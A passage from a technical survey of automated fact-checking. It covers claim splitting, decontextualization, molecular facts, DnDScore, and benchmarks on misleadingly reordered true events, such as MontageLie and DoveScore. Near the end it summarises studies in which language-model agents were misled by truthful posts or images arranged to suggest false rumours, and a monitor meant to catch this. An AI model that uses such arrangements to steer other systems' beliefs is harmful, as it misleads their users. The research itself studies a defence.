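Some systems split a claim into questions instead of statements, and a question can take something for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model might turn it into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which assumes that a Bollywood film won an Oscar that year and that there were Oscars that year, although the first ceremony took place in 1929.

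Their method asks a model to rewrite the question as a series:

1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
2. If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it?
3. If one has, which one?

The checker then receives the original claim, the evidence and all the questions, so it doesn't have to judge any part in isolation. But even the first question needs a qualifier, because the 1929 ceremony honoured films from 1927 and 1928, and the answer depends on whether the year refers to the ceremony or to the films.

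Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested the method on biomedical and Wikipedia claims, using three reasoning models and three differently worded prompts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. With QwQ-32B and one of the prompts, balanced accuracy on the full biomedical set was 73.7% without questions and 76.6% with either ordinary or presupposition-free questions. In that case, removing presuppositions from the questions did not improve accuracy further.

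Removing the presuppositions helped most with o4-mini on a sample of 300 biomedical claims, where it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8%. On the Wikipedia claims, it lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. The researchers did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions still contained presuppositions, so the weak results might be due to poor rewriting as much as to a flaw in the idea.

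### When splitting makes the verdict worse

Lost qualifiers are one reason why splitting can do more harm than good. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu and colleagues examined cases in which a checker judged the whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

- **Omitted context:** a key detail is missing, or a relation such as cause or contrast.
- **Ambiguity:** a claim contains an unclear pronoun, a vague reference or an incomplete name.
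- **Over-decomposition:** the splitter repeats information or breaks simple facts into too many pieces.
- **Altered meaning:** a claim adds, invents or contradicts something.

GPT-4o then checked a larger set of splits for these errors. The FActScore prompt mainly over-decomposed, while VeriScore tended to omit context. One passage said that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, would depend on several factors. The FActScore prompt produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't say what the factor affects. VeriScore left the factors out entirely. Its claims may keep their own modifiers, but they don't preserve the content of a sentence that is left out.

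Hu and colleagues compared verdicts with and without splitting. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent:

| Texts | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

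They conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to hurt strong checkers and short claims. One exception is that VeriScore's claims slightly helped GPT-4o-mini, the strongest checker in the study.

They explain it as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, with *k<sub>o</sub>* for the original text and *k<sub>d</sub>* for the simpler claims. Let *e<sub>r</sub>* be the error from a single search, and *E* the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. The change in accuracy is

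$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

Suppose *e<sub>r</sub>* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on short claims gains 11 points. A strong checker that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 4 points. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms.

They tested the prediction by joining between one and nine claims into a text and asking GPT-4o to split it into a fixed number of pieces. For texts with one claim, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

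The disadvantage of splitting short claims persists with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models short claims together with the relevant evidence. The largest model reached an F1 score of 86.2 without splitting, 85.9 when TriQua split the claims, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller model, TriQua scored 4 points lower than no splitting. One rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim, and TriQua was sometimes too strict about small details. Because the evidence was already supplied, this test could not measure whether splitting improves the search.

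Revising the claims can repair some of the damage. Hu and colleagues had a model look for the four kinds of error and revise its claims before they went to the checker. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the FActScore prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it had reached when the answers were not split.

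## How much context should be put back into a claim?

A splitter that has dropped a name or a condition can often put it back, because the full answer is still available. Researchers call this decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its original meaning when read alone. Deciding how much context to add is harder. Each added detail makes the claim clearer, but the checker must then find evidence for that detail too, and a wrong detail can make an otherwise true claim false.

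### Making a sentence stand alone

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, gave the definition that later work builds on. Take a sentence *s* and the sentences before it, its context *c*. A rewritten sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualization if it meets two conditions:

1. Readers can interpret *s′* without any context.
2. On its own, *s′* is true in exactly the same circumstances as *s* is in its context.

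One sentence in a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the football World Cup describes reaching the 2018 final as "their best result thus far". The rewritten sentence names the team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

The second condition covers only what a sentence states, not what it suggests. Choi and colleagues imagine the Croatia sentence as a reply to someone who asks whether the team has ever won the World Cup. The reply suggests "no", but the rewritten version doesn't have to preserve that. A claim can therefore meet the definition and still lose the point the answerer was making.

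Annotators made six kinds of edit. They replaced pronouns and vague phrases ("the copper statue" became "The Statue of Liberty"), completed partial names, added a phrase to a noun or to a whole sentence, and sometimes added background, such as the fact that Charles Darwin was an English naturalist. They also deleted words such as "therefore" and "for instance", which make no sense without the sentences before them. Only 3.5% of 200 sampled sentences had such a deletion. Deleting these words does no harm when a search engine displays one sentence, but in fact-checking it removes the visible sign of a linking claim. The advice in the migraine example would become "Your 70-year-old father can take the new drug for years", which is clear but no longer seems to depend on the trial.

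Of the 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in the training data, 60% needed edits to stand alone, 31% already stood alone, and annotators judged that small edits would not be enough for the other 9%. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because news and fiction had proved much harder in a pilot. Even so, two members of the team who reviewed 100 sentences found only 78.5% of the human versions sufficient and correct, against 67.5% for T5, a language model they had trained on the data. T5 rarely invented facts, but it sometimes failed to clarify names other than that of the page's subject.

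Training on thousands of examples soon became unnecessary. *Get the gist?* (Kane and Schubert, 2023) instead put a few examples in a general language model's prompt, and later fact-checking systems also rely on prompts.

Wei and colleagues at Google built SAFE in 2024. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes its three stages: a model extracts claims, revises them to resolve vague references, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. The revision step has the whole answer as context. VeriScore avoids a separate revision step by adding modifiers to the claims while it splits the answer. Liu and colleagues note that SAFE focuses instead on pronouns and definite references.

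### Two criteria for a molecular fact

A name may fit several people, so *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) recommends adding more context than SAFE's repairs do, while still limiting what a rewriter adds.

Let *I*(*c<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *r*) be the meaning of a claim *c<sub>i</sub>* in the context of the user's prompt *x* and the answer *r* that contains the claim. A rewritten claim *m<sub>i</sub>* is a molecular fact if it meets two criteria.

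- **Decontextuality:** read alone, *m<sub>i</sub>* has the meaning *I*(*c<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *r*). It has to identify the people, events and other circumstances uniquely.
- **Minimality:** among all the versions that meet the first criterion, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the one that the most documents support.

Let *M* be the set of versions that meet the first criterion, and *E*(*m*) the set of documents that fully support version *m*. The choice is then

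$$m_i = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

The first criterion is the same as Choi and colleagues' definition. They also asked for small edits, but gave no rule for choosing between several possible edits.

Gunjal and Durrett's main example comes from a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which credits her with a medal in athletics.

| Version of the claim | What a supporting document must show |
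|---|---|
| She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. | That some woman won a medal |
| Ann Jansson was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. | That someone called Ann Jansson won a medal |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. | That the footballer won a medal |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF, was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. | All of the above, plus her birth date and her club |

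A checker could pass the first two versions based on a page about someone else. The third and fourth both identify her, but the fourth includes her exact birth date, which few documents about her will give, so the third is the molecular fact.

For the same reason, it is better to use lasting, widely known descriptions. Gunjal and Durrett would call Jason Martin a "rugby player" rather than a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys, because more documents will confirm the first description.

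The formula describes an ideal that can't be calculated in practice, because nobody can count every supporting document in advance. It also can't rank the versions of many false claims. If the footballer never won a medal, no accurate document supports the third or fourth version, so both score zero. A rewriter has to guess which details documents usually mention.

A claim may also need less context than the first criterion requires. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a fault only if it would change the verdict. Their example is the claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The court isn't named, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so a checker is unlikely to reach the wrong verdict.

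### How the two-stage method works

Gunjal and Durrett used GPT-4 Turbo to write molecular facts in two stages.

1. **Find the ambiguity.** The model receives the claim and names its main subject. From its own knowledge, it lists other people or things with that name and picks the type of detail that would tell them apart, such as occupation, birth year or location. If it knows of only one, as with Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it returns "None".
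2. **Rewrite the claim.** The model receives the claim, the type of detail and the full answer. It looks up the detail in the answer and adds as little as possible.

One example in the prompt concerns the film producer David Heyman, who shares his name with a former chairman of a British health agency. Both are British, so the model should identify the producer by occupation rather than nationality. "Heyman is the founder of Heyday Films" then becomes "David Heyman, the film producer, is the founder of Heyday Films".

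Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's internal knowledge, which may introduce errors, and that it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity. The objection about knowledge applies mainly to the first stage, because the second takes the detail from the answer. If the model's knowledge includes only one Dick Hanley, it will not flag the name as ambiguous, and claims about people too obscure to be in that knowledge are probably the ones that most need a label.

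Taking details from the answer is also risky, because the answer is the text being checked and those details may be wrong. Claimify at least puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which words came from the original sentence and which came from elsewhere.

### What too much context costs

Long claims can make poor search queries. For 5% to 7% of the claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's test, a search with the short version found evidence that supported the fullest version, but a search with the fullest version did not.

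Adding context also makes an error harder to locate. If a rewritten claim contains two facts and fails, the verdict doesn't show which fact was wrong. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this with ChatGPT answers from a dataset of 812 claims.

1. They split the answers into atomic claims and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one, using either a plain prompt or SAFE's stricter one.
2. They kept the rewritten claims that also contained a second atomic claim from the same answer.
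3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an article that supported the answer's other claims but left out the second one.
4. A checker compared the original claim and the rewritten claim with the article.

For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". An article that confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation supports only the first version.

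| Share of all claims | Plain prompt | SAFE's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten claim contained a second claim, and a suitable article could be written | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| The original passed and the rewritten claim failed | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| It failed because of a detail that the claim did not need | 9.6% | 1.7% |

Gunjal and Durrett judged by hand whether the added detail was necessary, which accounts for the drop between the last two rows. They found that it often was. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs the words "in the US", and a checker should reject the longer version if the source doesn't mention the country.

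At these rates, biographies with 30 claims would average about three such failures each with the plain prompt and one in every two biographies with SAFE's prompt. But a model wrote the articles to omit the added detail, and real sources may well include it. The experiment therefore shows that unneeded context can change a verdict, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. It also didn't test the two-stage method, so it provides no evidence that molecular facts avoid the problem.

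### Accuracy on people who share a name

A second experiment tested the opposite danger, adding too little context. Gunjal and Durrett took 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies of people with ambiguous names and rewrote them in three ways. A small model called AlignScore checked each version against the Wikipedia pages of the people who share the name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

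| Version | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Plain rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting beat the atomic claims. Plain rewriting did best overall, but it beat molecular facts by only 11 claims out of 726.

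Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, which matter most to someone looking for errors, but the lead was again small in absolute terms. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 116 unsupported claims. The checker rejected 45 of them when they were written as molecular facts, 39 after plain rewriting and 26 in atomic form. Even with molecular facts, it still accepted about six in ten unsupported claims, so better wording removed only a small part of the problem.

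The supported claims show the trade-off between too little context and too much. In their atomic form, 16.2% of all 726 claims were true of the right person but also matched someone else's page. Molecular facts cut this to 9.2%, but the share of claims that annotators had found supported but that matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, the highest of any method. This rise is surprising because molecular facts are designed to keep claims easy to support.

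The evidence that molecular facts are more minimal comes from a human check of only 25 claims. "Ambiguous" here means the claim still didn't identify its subject well enough.

| Version | Minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Molecular facts | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Plain rewriting often added unnecessary details, while SAFE often added only the name. The differences are large enough to support a general pattern, but not precise rates. Length is a poor guide to minimality, since molecular facts averaged only about half a word shorter than the plain rewritings.

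All methods did poorly at the point where a biography switches from one person to another with no sign of the change. In a separate run with GPT-3.5, plain and SAFE rewriting did worse there than no rewriting, and molecular facts did somewhat better than SAFE. Accuracy rose considerably when the model also received Wikipedia's descriptions of the people involved.

The two-stage method assumes that each claim has only one ambiguous subject. That holds for most sentences in a biography, but not for "Hamilton succeeded Smith at the club", where both names may be ambiguous. Gunjal and Durrett tested accuracy only on English-language biographies, and they did not run the method in a complete system that writes an answer and then verifies it. Their criteria could apply to dates and conditions as well as names, but they left this for later work.

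Researchers still use the minimality criterion. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes a project that extracts reusable evidence from fact-checkers' articles. A sentence from such an article often contains a pronoun or refers to an earlier paragraph, so a model rewrites it, following Gunjal and Durrett's advice to add only what is needed.

### Showing the context without judging it

All these methods put the context into the claim, so the checker has to judge both together. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DNDSCORE*, separate the two. They illustrate the problem with an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino that calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. He was born decades later, but parts of the sentence are true:

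| Bare claim | Verdict | Rewritten claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director. | True | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. | False |
| He worked in 1930s cinema. | False | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. | False |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing. | True | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s. | False |

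The rewriting spreads a single error across all three claims. Splitting produced three separate facts, and adding the context merged them again.

Rewriting each sentence before splitting it causes a different problem. If the rewriter describes Tarantino as "an American filmmaker" in every sentence, the splitter will repeatedly produce the claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", and each copy passes the check and raises the score. Splitting may also remove the restored context from the other claims.

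DnDScore gives the checker the source document, the rewritten claim and the bare claim. The checker uses the rewritten claim only as context and judges whether the bare claim is true or false. In the example, the checker should read "He was a director", see from the context that "he" is Tarantino, and pass the claim without accepting the 1930s detail.

Wanner and colleagues also wrote a prompt called DnD that has a model produce the bare and rewritten claims together. This halves the number of model calls and pairs each bare claim with its own context.

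They compared the different orders on biographies from 12 language models, using the subject's Wikipedia page as the source, and on answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The two-step versions used molecular-fact prompts for the rewriting. The checker was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Average scores for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%.

| How the claims were made | What the checker judged | Biographies | Reddit answers |
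|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | Bare claim | 33.0% | 68.9% |
| Split, then rewrite | Rewritten claim | 46.0% | 74.9% |
| Rewrite, then split | Claim split from the rewritten sentence | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| DnD | Bare claim | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| DnD | Rewritten claim | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| Split only | Bare claim, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% | 79.2% |
| Split, then rewrite | Bare claim, with the rewritten claim as context | 46.4% | 87.7% |
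| Rewrite, then split | Claim split from the rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 61.5% | 80.2% |
| DnD | Bare claim, with the rewritten claim as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

The last four rows use DnDScore's prompt. Adding context raised the scores every time, but the effect of the order depended on the text. Rewriting first scored highest for biographies, while DnD scored highest for the Reddit answers.

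Repeated claims explain only a little of this. When Wanner and colleagues filtered out duplicates, the 61.5% score fell to 59.2%, and the score for the same order without context fell from 44.6% to 40.9%. The filter missed some repetitions, such as several versions of the claim that Dr. Dre was a rapper.

The extra context costs little. DnDScore used about 14% more input tokens than FActScore per biography, which amounted to less than a cent.

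### Are the higher scores more accurate?

A higher score after adding context is an improvement only if the checker had been wrongly rejecting true claims. Wanner and colleagues give examples of this. The checker rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family", perhaps because several princes have had that name, but accepted it with context. It also rejected "A bit can be abbreviated" until the context made clear that "bit" meant the unit of digital information.

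Adding context can also reveal that a claim is false. "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" was judged true on its own, since Perry did star in a sitcom. But the sitcom in the biography was *The Matt Payne Show*, in which he did not appear. With that context, DnDScore correctly rejected the claim.

Such stricter corrections were rare. Compared with judging the bare claims from DnD, DnDScore changed 17% of the verdicts on biographies, almost all from false to true. Only 0.5% of the claims changed from true to false, compared with about 3% when the checker judged the rewritten claims directly.

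Repairing unclear pronouns would produce this pattern, but so would a checker that relies too much on the context, which usually repeats the claim being tested. For example, a small model might be given the context "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series" and asked whether "She has appeared in several television series" is true. It could answer yes because the claim matches the context, without checking the source. Testing the checker with deliberately false context would show how often this happens, but Wanner and colleagues do not report such a test.

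Human labels offer limited support for the higher scores. Wanner and colleagues had an annotator label 100 claims from the Reddit answers, all chosen because their bare and rewritten versions had received different verdicts. The annotator did not see those verdicts.

| Checker's input | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | 16% |
| Rewritten claim | 77% |
| Bare claim with rewritten claim as context | 76% |

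The annotator found enough information to judge 54% of the bare claims and 88% of the rewritten ones. So when adding context changes the verdict, the new verdict is usually better. But these labels cover only disputed claims, and none come from the biographies, where scores varied the most. They also show no advantage for DnDScore over simply judging the rewritten claim.

Min and colleagues' human scores (58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT) allow a rough comparison on biographies. With the order that produced the highest average, DnDScore gave ChatGPT 69.6% and InstructGPT 70.2%. Both scores are too high, and the 16-point gap between the models disappears. The closest result for ChatGPT was 58.9%, from splitting first and then using the rewritten claims as context. The closest for InstructGPT was 43.4%, from DnD's bare claims with no context. The two studies split the text differently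 and may not have covered the same people, so small differences mean little, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the procedure with the highest score.

DnDScore can also let a false detail through. One biography gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the alias Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is a different wrestler's name. The rewritten claim "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career" failed because of the alias. DnDScore passed the bare claim "He began his wrestling career", which is correct, but the alias then gets checked only if the splitter made it a separate claim.

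### Matching the evidence to the claim

A checker needs relevant evidence as well as a well-worded claim, as Akhter and colleagues found in their February 2026 study of Twitter rumours. They checked by hand that the sub-claims made sense on their own, so missing context mattered less than it does in most systems.

According to one rumour, a Germanwings jet with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Annotators gave each of the rumour's four sub-claims a short passage of evidence. They marked three as true and the one about 148 people as false, because the plane carried 150. The rumour as a whole still counts as true, but a rule that rejects any text with a false part would have rejected it.

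Qwen3-14B judged the rumours with different combinations of evidence and labels:

| What the model received | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, matched evidence for each | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
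| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence for each | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Only the third row shows a clear gain from splitting. When the verdicts were correct but the evidence was repeated, the gain was too small to be statistically reliable.

Matched evidence without the labels gave a lower F1 than the unsplit rumours did, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher. Akhter and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble combining the small pieces into one verdict.

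A real system has to predict the labels, and some of its predictions will be wrong. On a smaller test set, the researchers replaced the human labels with ones predicted by Qwen. F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence, not far below the result with human labels, but fell to 0.434 with repeated evidence. The model seems to have recovered from many of the wrong labels when each had a short, relevant passage next to it.

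Two other datasets had no matched passages, so Akhter and colleagues could only repeat all the evidence and leave out the labels. Splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims about many subjects but made no reliable difference on claims about COVID-19.

This may explain some of the conflicting results on splitting. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, for example, splitting barely changed GPT-4's results, and the checker compared every atomic claim with the same document. In the rumour study, however, people selected the matched passages from articles already linked to each rumour. A working system would have to find those passages itself by using the claim as a search query, which is harder when the claim is unclear or overloaded.

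## How can true statements mislead through their order and arrangement?

A checker may receive a clear claim with matching evidence and still miss what readers infer from how the claims are arranged. Chan and colleagues use the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" to show that readers assume the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true. A splitter would turn it into one claim about the fight and one about the decision, and both would pass the check.

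The philosopher Paul Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a petrol station round the corner. The driver will assume the station is open, though the passer-by never says so, because otherwise the remark would be useless. Grice explained such inferences by the rules people expect each other to follow in conversation, such as being relevant and giving enough information. Another of his rules is to be orderly, which helps explain why people assume events happened in the order they hear about them.

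Speakers can cancel an implicature, but not a logical consequence, without contradicting themselves. For example, they can add "though not in that order" to the sentence about John and Marilyn. Grice also described implicatures that come from particular words, such as "but" and "therefore". Choi and colleagues' annotators deleted "therefore", among other words, to make sentences stand alone.

### A benchmark of reordered stories

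Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice when a text puts true events in a misleading order. They illustrate the problem with three sentences:

| True order | Misleading order |
|---|---|
| Mike hit Amy. | Amy went to the movies with John. |
| Mike and Amy broke up. | Mike hit Amy. |
| Amy went to the movies with John. | Mike and Amy broke up. |

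Readers of the second version will probably conclude that Amy's evening with John provoked Mike, which shifts the blame onto her. Both versions yield the same three atomic claims.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, came out in May 2025. It has 1,303 source texts, about half of them literary texts and half transcripts of TV series. Each comes with a correct summary, which averages 259 words against 4,202 for the source. The model gpt-4o-mini helped to turn each summary into four misleading ones:

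1. The model lists the events of the summary in chronological order.
2. An algorithm shuffles the list to a chosen degree.
3. The model writes a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, its instructions are to present the next event as happening after everything so far, without needless linking phrases.

The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. For *n* events,

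$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In the story about Amy, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the value is 2/3. The benchmark uses this value to set four levels of difficulty: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). The texts with the least shuffling are the hardest to detect. Ten events form 45 pairs, so an easy text reverses 36 to 40 of them and an extreme one only 3 to 6.

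Two people, one of them a study author, checked 200 of the misleading texts, 50 at each level. Across levels, they judged that 96% to 100% of the texts differed in meaning from the correct summary, 98% to 100% kept the events intact, and 94% to 98% read smoothly. The checks confirm that reordering changed the meaning, but they don't show what ordinary readers would infer about causes.

### How well checkers detect the reordering

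Zheng and colleagues measured each checker by its AUC (area under the curve), which shows how well its scores separate correct texts from misleading ones. If *s*<sub>c</sub> is the score of a randomly chosen correct text and *s*<sub>m</sub> that of a randomly chosen misleading one, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_c > s_m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_c = s_m)$$

The table gives the AUC in percent, so guessing would score 50:

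| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with gpt-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| gpt-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore gave high scores to correct and misleading texts alike, so it did no better than chance.

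For the last two rows, a model received the source and the whole summary and rated how consistent they were. With gpt-4o-mini, the average was 64%, almost 14 points higher than FActScore with the same underlying model. But this is still a weak result. ROUGE-2, an old measure that only counts the word pairs two texts share, reached 54.6% on the extreme texts, 4 points below gpt-4o-mini.

A text can also depart from chronological order without misleading anyone, as in a flashback. Zheng and colleagues therefore had the model retell both the correct and the misleading summaries using other narrative techniques without changing the meaning. The checkers' scores hardly changed, so unusual storytelling alone wasn't lowering them.

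### Scoring the order of events

Zheng and colleagues also propose a claim-by-claim method that takes order into account, called DoveScore. It has three components:

1. The decomposer splits the text into event claims, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptive claims, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", for which order doesn't matter.
2. The fact checker compares each claim with the source.
3. The sorter takes the event claims that passed and arranges them twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the text.

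Let *S<sub>E</sub>* be the share of event claims that pass, *S<sub>D</sub>* the share of descriptive claims that pass, and α the share of all claims that are about events. The order score *S<sub>EO</sub>* is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two sorted lists. Then

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\cdot S_D$$

Zheng and colleagues calculate a score for the misleading story about Amy, with the description of her added. All four claims pass, and three of them are about events, so α is 3/4. Two of the three event pairs are reversed, so *S<sub>EO</sub>* is 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.5, whereas the plain claim score is 1.

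Most errors of order in real answers are probably less drastic. Take an invented medical note in which a patient saw a doctor, took an antibiotic, developed a rash and went to hospital. The note also gives the patient's age and occupation. An answer repeats all six facts correctly but puts the rash before the antibiotic. One of the six event pairs is now reversed, which gives

$$\text{DoveScore} = \frac{4}{6}\cdot 1\cdot \frac{5}{6} + \frac{2}{6}\cdot 1 \approx 0.89$$

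The plain claim score is again 1. DoveScore falls to 0.89, which still looks like a good result even though the swap hides a possible allergic reaction. The penalty also shrinks as the text gets longer. With 20 events and 10 descriptive claims, all true, swapping two neighbouring events would lower the score only to about 0.996. Zheng and colleagues suggest using DoveScore to filter medical reports and legal testimony, where a single reversal can matter a great deal. A filter based only on the total score would let many such reversals through, so flagging each reversed pair would be safer.

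On MontageLie, DoveScore with gpt-4o-mini had an average AUC of 65.25%, almost 15 points higher than FActScore but only 1 point higher than the same model reading the whole text. On the extreme texts, DoveScore did slightly worse (57.87% against 58.57%). It also needs many more model calls. Its main advantage over whole-text reading is that it can show which claims are false and which events are out of order.

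GAMUT, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 1,813 questions, each with its own checklist. If a good answer has to describe a process, the checklist has one item for each step and another for the order of the required steps. An answer that gives the steps in the wrong order therefore fails a whole item, however many steps there are.

Suppose a checklist has five items at one level of importance, the four steps of a process and their correct order, and an answer gives all four steps but swaps two. If the judge treats the correct order as missing, the answer scores 4/5, or 0.8, at that level. If the judge decides that the answer contradicts the correct order, the answer loses two points and the item counts twice in the denominator, so the score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33. This penalty is much stronger than DoveScore's. However, people have to verify each checklist in advance, including which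 sequences matter, so the method can't check answers to questions that don't have a prepared checklist.

### Do newer models notice?

The models in these experiments are now old, and nobody seems to have published MontageLie results for 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from tests of related skills.

One of these skills is working out the order of events, which is the sorter's job. Zheng and colleagues single out the sorter as a critical component that needs more research. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models recover the time relations between events in narratives, such as whether one event ended before another began. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the types of relation, GPT-6-Luna scored 0.463 on the shortest passages but 0.033 on passages with more than 40 events.

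Many of the mistakes were serious. The test compares the start and end of one event with the start and end of the other, making four comparisons. In 19% (DeepSeek) to 30% (Qwen) of the wrong answers, the model got all four wrong, as happens when a model reverses the order of two events. Classifying exact time relations is harder than putting a short list in order, so a sorter may do better than these scores imply. But a sorter for MontageLie also has to find the events in sources of up to 9,937 words.

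Other studies examine whether models accept a conclusion that true statements only suggest. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models collections of truthful social media posts, arranged to favour a rumour that no single post established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One collection first mentioned that a police officer was present when an attack began, and then that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

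The researchers illustrate the difference between suggestion and support with the claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make the closure plausible but don't establish it, whereas an accurate quotation from the official notice does. They built a monitor that checks for at least one post that establishes the claim. If the monitor finds none and the posts as a whole strongly promote the claim, it warns the model, which may then answer "uncertain".

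With the monitor, four models made correct decisions 6 to 29 percentage points more often. But a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to them. In their best setting, the models scored 68% to 77%. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the claims that weren't rumours, partly because it doesn't combine posts. Some of its benefit may therefore come from making the models more cautious in general.

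In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models, this time with authentic images and accurate captions. Six models from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families accepted between 49% and 70% of the false conclusions that the images suggested. When they instead saw images sampled from the whole recording, they accepted about 8% on average, whether the images were in order or shuffled. Misleading the models therefore depended on which images were chosen as well as how they were arranged, but the study doesn't separate these two effects.

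The researchers also asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to distinguish misleading image sequences from harmless ones in one subject area. Its AUC was 51% when it saw the images one at a time and 63% when it saw the whole sequence, close to the MontageLie results for FActScore and whole-text reading. The test included only 42 misleading sequences, and the researchers note that timestamps may explain part of the improvement.

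### Can logic detect a misleading claim?

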